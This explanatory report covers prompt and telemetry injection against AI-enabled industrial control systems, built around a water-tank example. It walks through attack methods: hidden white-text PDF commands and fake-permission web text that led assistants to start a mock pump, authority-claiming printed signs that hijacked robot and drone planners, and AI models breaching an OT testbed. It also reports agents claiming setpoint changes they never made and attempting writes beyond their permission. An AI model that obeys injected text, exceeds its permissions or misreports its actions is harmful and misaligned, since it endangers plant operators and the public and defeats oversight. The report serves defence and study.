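# Prompt injection and telemetry injection against AI-enabled control systems, and detection by runtime monitors

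## How an AI-enabled control system works and how false input can steer it

In an AI-enabled control system, a learned model or a language-model agent chooses, adjusts or recommends the commands that run physical equipment, such as a pump, a chiller or a vehicle. The system is a form of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and run physical equipment. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, uses a wider definition that covers any OT system with an AI component anywhere in the system or its network, even if that component only forecasts when a machine will need maintenance.

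A control system bases its commands on its inputs, and adding an AI widens the range of those inputs. Besides sensor values, they may include alarms, log entries, maintenance notes and camera images, some of which come from people outside the control room. An attacker who can write to one of these sources, or channels, can change the commands without breaking into the model or the controller. Most such attacks are called prompt injection or telemetry injection. One defence during operation is a runtime monitor that checks for signs of attack, with a fallback controller ready to take over.

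### The control loop

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, lists the parts of a loop as sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves and motors, and the signals that pass between them. The equipment under control is called the process. In a closed loop, the result of each action feeds back into the next one.

The worked example from here on is a small water tank that a pump fills and customers draw from. The level sensor gives a reading every 10 seconds. Its random noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 m, so about two readings in three fall within a centimetre of the true level. The inlet and outlet each have a flow meter.

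The system uses these measurements to form a state estimate, its best guess at the true level. If the pump delivers 0.03 cubic metres a second and customers draw 0.02, the water in a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres rises by a millimetre a second, so the next reading should be about a centimetre higher. The system weighs that prediction against the new reading to produce the estimate. Simple plants skip this step and use the raw reading.

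The controller compares the estimate with the setpoint, or target value, which is 2.0 m here. The tank's controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed cycle. When the level is low, the PLC speeds up the pump, which is the actuator. The level rises, the sensor reports the rise, and the cycle starts again. Once the level has settled, the pump delivers water at the same rate as customers draw it.

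| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Floor area of the tank | 10 m² |
| Target level | 2.0 m |
| Float switch stops the pump | 2.8 m |
| Overflow | 3.0 m |
| Maximum pump flow | 0.05 m³/s |
| Demand | 0.02 m³/s |
| Level sensor | one reading every 10 s, noise 0.01 m |
| Flow meters | two, on the inlet and the outlet |

A loop like this can correct for a leak or a burst of demand but not for a false reading, because it holds the reported level steady. If the sensor reads half a metre too low, the PLC will keep the reported level at 2.0 m and the true level at 2.5 m, even though every part of the loop is working as designed.

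The float switch in the table is outside the control loop. It floats at 2.8 m and is wired directly to the pump, bypassing the PLC and the network. If the assumed attacker works through software or text, the switch is a trusted channel, meaning that the attacker cannot write its values.

### Where the AI sits

An AI can itself be the controller in the fast loop. Most controllers there still use PID, a short formula that responds to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that many controllers trained this way tune or extend PID instead of replacing it. Some control the process directly. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several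 reinforcement-learning agents from the automation company Yokogawa do this for acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and then connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. Both articles give the companies' account.

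A learned controller can also behave badly without an attack, which complicates monitoring. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one over 90 simulated days and then three days on the real system. Although the simulation was calibrated to the plant, the learned controller performed worse on the real system than in simulation, and it kept supply much less secure than the rule-based controller did.

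In experiments, language models have run the fast loop directly. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a heating and cooling system in which, at each time step, a model received the objective, some examples and the current readings, and returned a thermostat or fan setting. More often, the language model works one level up, changing setpoints while ordinary controllers handle moment-to-moment control. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this pattern for faults in continuous processes, with the agent adjusting a few setpoints and leaving the low-level loops unchanged. In the tank system, likewise, a language-model agent reads levels, alarms and maintenance notes and changes the setpoint, while the PLC runs the pump.

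*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a real plant of this kind, an air-drying system in South Korea that several research groups use daily. Language-model agents changed its setpoints through a layer of fixed software that checked every command. In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the dew point or temperature into its target band. The checking layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received, 15 of them because the agent had named a setpoint it was not permitted to change in that run. The agents had to learn from these refusals which setpoint they could use. Even with no attacker present, the agents' accounts of their own actions were poor evidence of what had happened. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. During one of these runs, an agent issued no command for over three hours while it reported five changes, four of them with values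 supposedly read back from the plant.

In the same work, the agents' prompt contained lessons that operators had first recorded in the operating journal. In tests on replayed incidents, Joo and Kim removed the relevant lesson from the prompt in two tasks but left it in the searchable journal. The score fell by about 0.2 on a scale with a maximum of roughly 1. The agents rarely searched the journal, but they used the lessons in the prompt. A false lesson there would presumably affect them to a similar degree, so it matters who writes the notes.

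Finally, an AI can work outside the control loop and advise the operators, who make the changes themselves. An operator can reject bad advice, but may well accept it if they see the same false evidence as the AI. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists false information that leads operators to take harmful actions as a possible incident at a plant, with or without AI.

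CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models mostly in the layers that run the plant, and language models mostly in the business layers above them. They advise owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Joo and Kim's language-model agents made no safety decisions, but they did write to a live plant, so the separation between business and plant layers no longer keeps language models away from equipment.

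### The attacks and the defences

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. In the indirect form, the attacker never touches the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the operator's request and a sentence in somebody's document. David C expects that developers may never fully close this gap. He advises them to assume that, in the worst case, an attacker gains direct use of whatever tools the model can call, which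 in the tank example means control of the setpoint.

Telemetry is the data a system records about its own operation. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, divide it into logs (text records of events), metrics (measurements over time) and traces (the path of a request through several services). Telemetry injection means causing attacker-chosen content to enter the logs, metrics or sensor readings a system acts on. Pasquini and colleagues studied agents that repair computer systems, and the attacker they describe needs no privileged access. When an outsider's faulty request causes an error, the log may store part of the request, which the agent later reads. In a physical plant, telemetry injection also includes false values from a level sensor or flow meter. An instruction hidden in a log entry is both prompt injection and telemetry injection, because prompt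 injection is defined by what the attacker writes and telemetry injection by where it ends up.

A runtime monitor checks inputs, process state or commands during operation and can raise an alarm or block a command. For the tank, one monitor might scan maintenance notes for text addressed to the agent, another might compare the reported level with the flows, and a third might refuse any setpoint above a fixed maximum. A monitor's false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, and its detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm. Lowering one usually raises the other. For example, a monitor that waits for more readings raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect an attack. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns.

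The fallback is the simpler, verified controller or safe state that takes over when the AI is no longer trusted. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the learned controller under a monitor, with a verified controller as backup. This arrangement is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. For the tank, ignoring the agent and letting the PLC hold the level at 2.0 m works against a corrupted agent but not a corrupted level sensor, because the PLC reads the same sensor. Stopping the pump prevents overflow in both cases, but demand then lowers the level by 2 mm a second and empties the tank in about 17 minutes.

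### Obeying text and believing data

False input can mislead a language model in two ways, and a monitor has to look for different things in each. Suppose the attacker can write maintenance notes for the tank. One false note contains an order, worded as if from management, to hold the level at 3.1 m. An agent that raises the setpoint because of this note has obeyed text it should have treated as data, since a maintenance note is a record of work done.

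A different note records, without giving an order, that a technician tested the level sensor and found that it reads 0.7 m too high. An agent that accepts this false record will reason correctly from it that a true level of 2.0 m would show as 2.7 m, and will raise the setpoint to 2.7 m. Because the sensor is actually accurate, the tank fills to 2.7 m. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish their attack from ordinary prompt injection on similar grounds. In their attack, the agent keeps its assigned goal, but the planted entries offer a plausible but wrong explanation that makes a harmful repair look like the best one. Real entries can combine false data with instructions, since a false diagnosis often comes with a suggested remedy.

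A monitor can catch the order to hold 3.1 m in two ways. The order looks odd in a maintenance note, and the resulting command is above the rim of the tank, where a fixed limit would catch it. The false test record looks like a true one, and 2.7 m is below the float switch. The flow meters cannot expose the false record either, because they show only how fast the level changes. To catch it, a monitor needs a second measurement of the level or a record of the sensor test that the attacker could not write.

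False sensor values are a case of this second failure, and they can steer a system that has no language model. The PLC acts on them directly, and a learned controller in its place would do the same.

### How much time the tank allows

The worst case for overflow is a pump at full power, whether the attacker got there through a false setpoint or a false reading. The level then rises at the net inflow divided by the floor area:

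(0.05 − 0.02) / 10 = 0.003 m/s

The water has to rise one metre to go from 2.0 m to the rim at 3.0 m. At 0.003 m/s, this takes about 333 seconds, or five and a half minutes, assuming demand stays at 0.02 m³/s. If customers stopped drawing water, the level would rise at 0.005 m/s and reach the rim in 200 seconds. At 0.003 m/s, the water reaches the float switch after 267 seconds, which leaves 67 seconds before overflow if the switch fails.

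The defenders have those 333 seconds to detect the attack, decide to act, and switch to the fallback. The level sensor takes 33 readings in that time. The water rises 0.03 m between readings, three times the standard deviation of the noise, so a sensor that has not been tampered with would show the rise within a few readings. An earlier attack can shorten the time available. Once the false calibration note has raised the water to 2.7 m, the pump at full speed fills the tank to the rim in 100 seconds.

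Other processes are slower. In Joo and Kim's plant, the dew point took 15 to 21 minutes to enter its band after the first accepted command, and the chamber temperature took about an hour. An operator there could read an alarm and walk to a panel in time. At the tank, a monitor that needs ten readings before it raises an alarm uses 100 of the tank's 333 seconds.

The attacker may also be able to falsify sensor readings. If the level sensor falsely reports a steady 1.5 m, the PLC will run the pump at full speed, and the two flow meters will show water entering faster than it leaves, which is inconsistent with a steady level. An attacker who can also falsify the flow readings can remove that inconsistency, leaving the float switch at 2.8 m as the only accurate sensor. Defenders therefore need to know, for each kind of false input, which attacks leave a trace that a monitor can detect and whether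 there is time to act on it.

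## Listing which inputs an attacker can write and which commands the AI can give

Securing an AI-enabled control system starts with listing its inputs and who can write to each, along with its outputs and how much the AI can do with each without a person. Whether a false input leaves a trace depends on which other channels the attacker controls. The input list must also include everything the monitor, the fallback and the operators read, because a false reading can mislead them as easily as it misleads the AI.

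### The inputs

For each input, the owner traces the content back to its origin, which may be several steps before the server that stores it. For example, a maintenance note in a well-protected database may have come from a contractor's phone. For logs, software can do part of this tracing automatically. The owner then records who can write the input, whether they would have to break in to do so, and how much they can change it. For a sensor, the limit is the range of values that the receiving device accepts. For text, it depends on whether the writer fills in a free field or picks from a menu.

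Suppose that the tank's level sensor and flow meters report over the plant network, and that contractors file maintenance notes through a web form.

| Input | Who can write it | How far they can move it | Break-in needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Anyone who controls the plant network or can reach the sensor | Any level from 0 to 3.0 m | Yes, into the network or the site |
| Inlet flow meter | Anyone who controls the plant network | Any flow from 0 to 0.05 m³/s | Yes |
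| Outlet flow meter | Anyone who controls the plant network | Any flow the meter can report | Yes, though customers change the true flow by drawing water |
| Alarm list | Anyone who controls the plant network | Extra or missing alarms | Yes |
| Maintenance notes | Staff and contractors | Any text | No |
| Float switch | Anyone who can reach the tank | Pump stopped, or not stopped at 2.8 m | Yes, into the site |

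The maintenance notes are the easiest input to attack. The PLC does not read them, so they could not directly affect the pump until the owner added the agent.

Customers can influence the outlet meter but cannot forge its readings. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, relies on a similar distinction in mobile networks, where a learned controller shifts load between cells. Phone owners can shape the measurement reports their phones send. The base station also keeps its own traffic counters, which a phone owner can raise only by generating real traffic.

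### The outputs

To list the commands the AI can give, the owner traces each tool or login the AI holds to the equipment it can control. The AI may advise a person who makes the change, prepare a change for approval, or make the change directly. The entry should describe what the AI's account can do, which can be more than its designers intended. Joo and Kim's agents repeatedly tried to change setpoints outside their permission, and only the checking layer stopped them.

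| Output of the tank's agent | Authority | Worst result under an attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Level setpoint | Writes directly | Too high: water reaches the float switch in 267 seconds. Too low: the tank empties in about 17 minutes |
| Repair orders | Asks for approval | A technician "corrects" an accurate sensor |
| Messages to operators | Advises | An operator makes a harmful change |
| Pump speed | None, since the PLC sets it | No direct effect |

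Filling in the first row shows that the tank has a float switch to prevent overflow but nothing equivalent to keep it from running empty. A minimum setpoint in the PLC would stop a misled agent from draining the tank, but it would not help if the level sensor read too high, because the PLC would still stop the pump.

An agent's output can also become its input. If its repair orders go into the same log as the maintenance notes, the agent will later read any mistaken orders as part of the plant's history.

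Many owners could not fill in the authority column today. The SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, surveyed industrial organisations about AI in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could. An AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor typically each supply a part, and none documents whether the combined system can send commands. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checking AI setpoints against the equipment's limits before they reach the controller.

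Since the 37% includes pilots, the figures suggest that fewer than one in ten surveyed organisations runs an AI that it knows can write to a control system. The figures are a rough guide, because neither SANS's announcement of the results, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), nor Help Net Security's article gives the number of respondents. The announcement also mentions a sponsor, apparently the security vendor OPSWAT, whose director of product marketing was due to present the findings with Hoffman.

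A second survey, by Takepoint Research, also found few completed inventories. It asked industrial organisations about their use of AI for OT security and was sponsored by the vendors Nozomi Networks and BlastWave. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. An owner who does not know whether an AI can write to the control system should record that it can, until a test on non-production equipment proves that it cannot.

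### Three kinds of attacker

The inventory describes what different people could do, and a monitor's designer has to choose which of them to defend against. Al-Eryani separates three attackers that he finds discussions often confuse. Two equations, simplified from his model and applied to the tank, make the difference clear:

reported level = true level + noise + attacker's addition

next true level = present level + (inflow − outflow) × 10 s / 10 m²

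The truthful attacker changes the real conditions and leaves every reading accurate. A large customer might draw water heavily every evening for weeks, until the agent raises the setpoint to 2.6 m to keep more in reserve. At that level the water is 0.4 m below the rim, so a pump at full power would fill the tank in 133 seconds instead of 333. Al-Eryani expects runtime assurance to contain this attacker, because the monitor still receives the true level and can switch to the fallback before the water gets too high.

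The channel attacker controls the last term of the first equation on a fixed set of channels, and can make it as large as they like. Al-Eryani also assumes this attacker can influence the AI's output, for example through a poisoned model. Someone who reports a water level of 1.5 m when it is actually 2.0 m is a channel attacker, and so is someone who files a false maintenance note, even though the note is text rather than a number. Al-Eryani's proofs about what a monitor can guarantee cover only this attacker.

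The infrastructure attacker changes the system's equations. For example, a bypass pipe around the inlet meter would let in water that the meter doesn't measure. Both flow meters would still be accurate, but the difference between their readings would no longer predict the water level, so a monitor that relies on that prediction would be wrong. Al-Eryani's example is a compromised base station, and he states that none of his results apply to it.

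Whether a channel counts as trusted therefore depends on the attacker. The float switch is safe from someone who writes over the network, but not from someone who can cut its wire.

### Why authentication does not make a reading true

Owners often respond to a writable channel by adding authentication, which lets the receiver verify which device or account sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. This shortens the list of people who can write to the channel. If the level sensor signs its readings, an attacker on the plant network can no longer replace them without stealing the sensor's key.

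However, a signature confirms who sent a reading, not whether the reading matches the water level. Al-Eryani points out that a phone can accurately report a radio condition that its owner created on purpose, and every cryptographic check will pass. Suppose the tank's sensor hangs above the water and measures the distance to the surface. If someone holds a board under it, the sensor will correctly measure the distance to the board and sign the result. The PLC will receive an authentic reading that the tank is nearly full and will stop the pump.

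The board has the same effect on the monitor as a false value written over the network, although nobody forged a message. The attacker is not Al-Eryani's truthful attacker, because the water level did not change to match the reading.

Text has the same weakness. A caller imitating a manager's voice could tell a contractor that the level sensor reads 0.7 m too high, and the contractor might record this in good faith under a genuine login. In the SANS survey, one in five respondents reported social engineering of site staff using deepfakes. Help Net Security reports that staff at industrial plants often approve field changes by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice.

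Authentication also can't ensure that the AI's outputs are correct, because a misled agent sends its setpoint under its own valid login and the PLC accepts it. Al-Eryani argues that permission is tied to the sender and stays the same, while the right command depends on the system's current state.

### How hard it is to break in

An attacker would have to break in to write most of the inputs in the tank's table, so the safety of those inputs depends on how hard it is to break in. In October 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American technology and defence contractor, published a laboratory test in which AI models attacked a testbed that imitated a factory and contained real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the models achieved all eight objectives. One run took a little over 16 minutes from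 the first breach of the network's perimeter to actions in the control zone. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could.

One model found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. An attacker who controlled the gateway could send commands to the PLCs while falsifying the operators' screens. Listing the 14 channels separately in an inventory would overstate the protection, since one break-in exposes them all. In the tank's table, the level sensor, both flow meters and the alarm list share the plant network, so the owner should mark them as a group. An operator who approves the agent's changes from a screen on that network also lacks independent evidence.

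InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes the test's findings as preliminary and the laboratory as isolated. Booz Allen gave two unnamed models the network's address ranges and general directions. A person had to approve each exploit and each action with a physical effect, so the test did not establish that a model would complete such an attack alone. The 16-minute figure comes from a single run.

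Firewalls, network segmentation and endpoint protection also delayed or blocked some actions, although the models often found another route. In one run, a local-control setting on the equipment prevented a motor from being started remotely. Like the tank's float switch, that setting acted at the machine itself.

Attackers also reach such systems outside the laboratory. Help Net Security reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states over about six months, causing pressure loss and flooding. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

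An attacker inside the control zone may be able to command the PLC directly, without misleading the agent. False readings are still useful to such an attacker because they hide the effects from operators and monitors. Prompt injection through a maintenance note matters because it can move the setpoint without a break-in. A break-in, where one is needed, may give defenders their best chance to respond. The model needed 16 minutes to reach the control zone, and the tank can overflow in 333 seconds, about a third of that time.

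### Limiting the AI's access to the plant

CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies also cover these connections in their voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the plant. Where data must cross into business networks, they recommend one-way transfers through a staging area that the owner audits.

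The agencies urge caution about giving AI direct control of equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI updates control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, alternative sensors or predefined points in the process at which a person must step in. They ask owners to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and to log the inputs and outputs of both. The AI should have its own identity in those logs so that investigators can tell its actions from an operator's.

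A one-way flow suits an AI that only advises. To change setpoints itself, the tank's agent needs a route back to the PLC, so the owner must either guard that route or have an operator enter each new setpoint. Waiting for the operator would do little harm here, because the PLC keeps holding the old level in the meantime. A learned controller that adjusted the pump every 10 seconds could not wait for a person to approve each change. A one-way flow also does not keep false content away from the AI, since the contractor's note would still reach the agent and shape its advice.

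CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for the switch decided in advance. Operators may not be able to keep up manual control for long. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) describes a separate SANS survey of 696 practitioners, in which only 15% said that their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The tank can revert to the PLC instead, but the owner has to store the 2.0 m setpoint where the agent cannot overwrite it.

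## Instructions hidden in the text and images an AI controller reads

A contractor can write to the tank's maintenance notes without breaking in, but a note affects the water only if the language model turns it into a command. Researchers have shown that text in documents and on printed signs can change pump settings, driving commands and landing sites, mostly in tests with mock-ups, photographs and simulators.

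### How a sentence becomes a command

A language model reads a single stream of text called its context. The agent's software assembles the context from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the operator's request and the results of earlier tool calls. Markers separate these parts, but the model reads the markers as text too. The model learns in training to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing enforces that weighting when it runs.

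In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the security blogger veganmosfet printed the exact context that a small agent sent to Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. When the agent fetched values from a mock control system, the software pasted them into a block that opened with the marker for a user's turn. Only an inner tag identified them as tool output.

The model also issues its commands as text. To use a tool, it writes the tool's name and settings in an agreed format, and the agent's software recognises the format and runs the tool. Suppose an operator asks the tank's agent for a routine check. The agent fetches the maintenance notes, one of which contains the false order to hold the level at 3.1 m. That order is now in the model's context with the operator's request, and the model may write a call that sets the level to 3.1 m. If it does, the software sends the call under the agent's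 own login, and the PLC speeds up the pump.

A hidden instruction also stays in the agent's context for the rest of the task. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In tasks with four tool calls and no defense, injections succeeded 60.53% of the time when they arrived with the first result, 15.38% with the second, 5.88% with the third and 0% with the last. An agent that begins each check by reading the maintenance notes therefore gives an instruction hidden there the most chances to work.

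### A hidden sentence and a mock pump

In July 2025, veganmosfet's *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* demonstrated the whole route from a document to a control command. The assistant was Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. An open-source connector gave it tools to read and write values in WinCC, Siemens' software for supervising a plant. veganmosfet built a simple mock-up to stand in for WinCC.

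The user asked the assistant only to summarize a PDF that had arrived by email. The PDF looked to a human reader like a request for a salary review, but it also contained a partly encoded instruction to switch on a pump, written in small white type on a white background. The assistant wrote an ordinary summary and also called the tool that writes values, setting the pump to "on". No confirmation box appeared because the user had earlier clicked "always accept" for this kind of request.

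The test ran on a mock-up, and the damaged machines in the blog post's story were fictional. The mock-up had no pump, no PLC to reject a start at the wrong moment, and no interlocks (logic that blocks unsafe combinations of commands). At a real plant, any of these might have stopped the command or limited its effect. The post also describes a single success without saying how many attempts failed. The "always accept" click mattered because a user who had asked for a summary would probably have questioned a request to start a pump.

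However, the assistant and the connector were real, and the document had nothing to do with the plant. An owner who lists only the plant data an agent reads would have missed the document. If the tank's agent also summarises email, anyone who can send an email can write to one of its inputs.

In November 2025, veganmosfet repeated the attack on six models, this time with invisible text on a web page that the agent fetched. All six switched on the mock pump. The same text worked on all four open models, which ranged from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters. It contained a fake error message followed by an invented exchange in which the user gave permission. GPT-4o required a different text that presented the task as a game. GPT-5 took the most effort, and the text that worked disguised the write command as part of a riddle.

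The attack succeeded even though the agent had standing instructions to prefer read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the writing tool's description warned that it controlled real equipment. The agent also had no permission check. The results can't be used to rank the models by success rate, because veganmosfet adjusted the text until it worked and did not count attempts. veganmosfet advises removing every tool that can write to the control system and also disabling writing in the control system itself.

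### Printed signs and robot planners

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can read a notice on a wall much as it reads an email. Some robots use such a model as a planner that views the scene and chooses the next action.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested planners on a sorting task. They gave three models overhead photographs of a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note below the baskets. Each model also received a command that, if followed correctly, would put a fruit in the blue basket. Twenty of the notes were attacks, and a twenty-first wished the reader a nice day. Each model was tested ten times on every combination of note, three table layouts and three wordings of the command, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the model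 chose both the item and the basket that the note called for.

The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never changed the result. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked on any model, while notes presented as coming from the system, an operator or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and 63% to 80% on Gemini, depending on the command.

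A more detailed command made the robot more vulnerable to notes that rewrote the sorting rule. These notes failed every time when the operator's command simply named a basket. When the command spelled out the rule, they worked in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini, apparently because there was now a rule to replace.

Each model also had to explain its choice briefly, and in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the notes and deferred to them, so a defence has to change how much weight a model gives to text in the scene. Their evidence is a keyword search of the explanations, which may not describe how a model reached its decision. Still, the result suggests a simple check that flags any plan whose explanation cites text from the scene.

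Such a check would also raise false alarms. The published percentages imply that Gemini mentioned and rejected the note in about 376 trials and followed it in about 529, so roughly two in five alarms would have been false. The check may also work less well on newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

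Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to inattention to the notes, which larger or bolder text might overcome. This explanation is incomplete, because in their own data Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about a fifth of the failed attacks (some 345 trials), compared with 90 trials in which it complied.

### Why another study found rates of 70% to 98%

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1, that answered questions about a scene, planned tasks or gave directions. They report attack success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation, although rates for some combinations of model and task fell well below that range. The rate against Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 35%.

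Much of the difference from the sorting study comes from the scoring. Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's output contained a target word from the sign, such as "stop", so a reply that quoted the sign to reject it could count as a success. In the sorting study, an attack succeeded only if the model chose a particular basket and sometimes a particular item.

The signs differed as well. Samarakoon and colleagues averaged their results over twenty fixed notes, including the five labels that never worked. Ling and colleagues generated a large pool of candidate texts, kept the one that a model could read most reliably, and placed it where a vision model's attention was strongest. Their signs also addressed the model by name. In a small preliminary test, all four models obeyed a sign with the right name and ignored one with the wrong name.

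Both studies tested GPT-4o. In the sorting task, notes that claimed authority succeeded against it about 72% of the time on average. In the simulations by Ling and colleagues, the attack success rate against it was 88% to 98%. Most of the gap between the studies therefore disappears when the comparison uses the strongest notes instead of the average.

Ling and colleagues also drove a small ground vehicle past printed signs, and the attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of attempts across six models. At one metre, 81% to 99% of attempts succeeded, but at five metres only 5% to 36% did. Larger text would extend the range. Success fell to between 3% and 31% when the camera saw the sign from 60 degrees to the side, although the researchers describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle.

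### Drones, vehicles and signs that give no order

In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), the attacker tunes a sign before printing it, and only needs to be able to query the model and see its answers. The attacker first searches for effective wording, then adjusts features such as colour, scoring each sign on many images so that it still works when the camera's view changes.

A sign's wording affected the attack's success more than its appearance did, but both mattered. In drone-landing images judged by GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, even after the search had tuned their appearance. Signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, and tuning both wording and appearance raised the rate to 72.75%. The rate was still 71% on images the search had not used.

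For a physical test, Burbano and colleagues put a second robot in the path of a small robotic vehicle and photographed the scene with the vehicle's camera. The correct command was to stop. GPT-4o wrongly told the vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the second robot, and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, an open model, the corresponding rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

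The drone experiment ran in a flight simulator with two rooftops, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. A sign on the debris-covered roof saying it was safe to land diverted the drone in 92% of runs. Like the false sensor-test record at the tank, the sign made the wrong action look right with a false claim instead of an order, so a filter that searched only for commands would have missed it.

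Signs can also mislead a person who relies on a model's advice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, photographed text through AI glasses in more than 200 places and tested 12 models. Attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time in simulation and up to 60% in real scenes. Some attacks used text in languages the wearer could not read, and others used fluorescent text that people were unlikely to notice. A technician at the tank who asked such glasses whether a valve was safe to open would face the same risk.

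### Whether anyone has done this to a working plant

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a prompt injection against an operating physical plant. The experiments above used a mock control system, photographs, simulators and small test vehicles. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, records where researchers validated each attack, including in simulations, in staged scenes and on real robots.

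The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. So far, few plants run an AI that can write to the control system, so attackers have had few targets. A successful injection could also be hard to recognise afterwards. Unless the owner has kept a record of everything the AI read, an investigator might find only an unexplained setpoint change.

### How often injections work on current models

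The models in the sign experiments are older than today's leading models, which resist hidden instructions much better, at least in office and programming tasks. Developers publish the evidence in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Several cards use a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company that also runs public contests in which entrants attack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such contest in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

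The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The table lists its results alongside OpenAI's own and an earlier result from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
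| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 27.0% within 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other, so the two companies must have used different attacks or settings. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore do not show how much safer one model is than the other.

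The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one successful attack within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. This is probably because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail after a few. An attacker who keeps failing against one target may therefore have more success with another.

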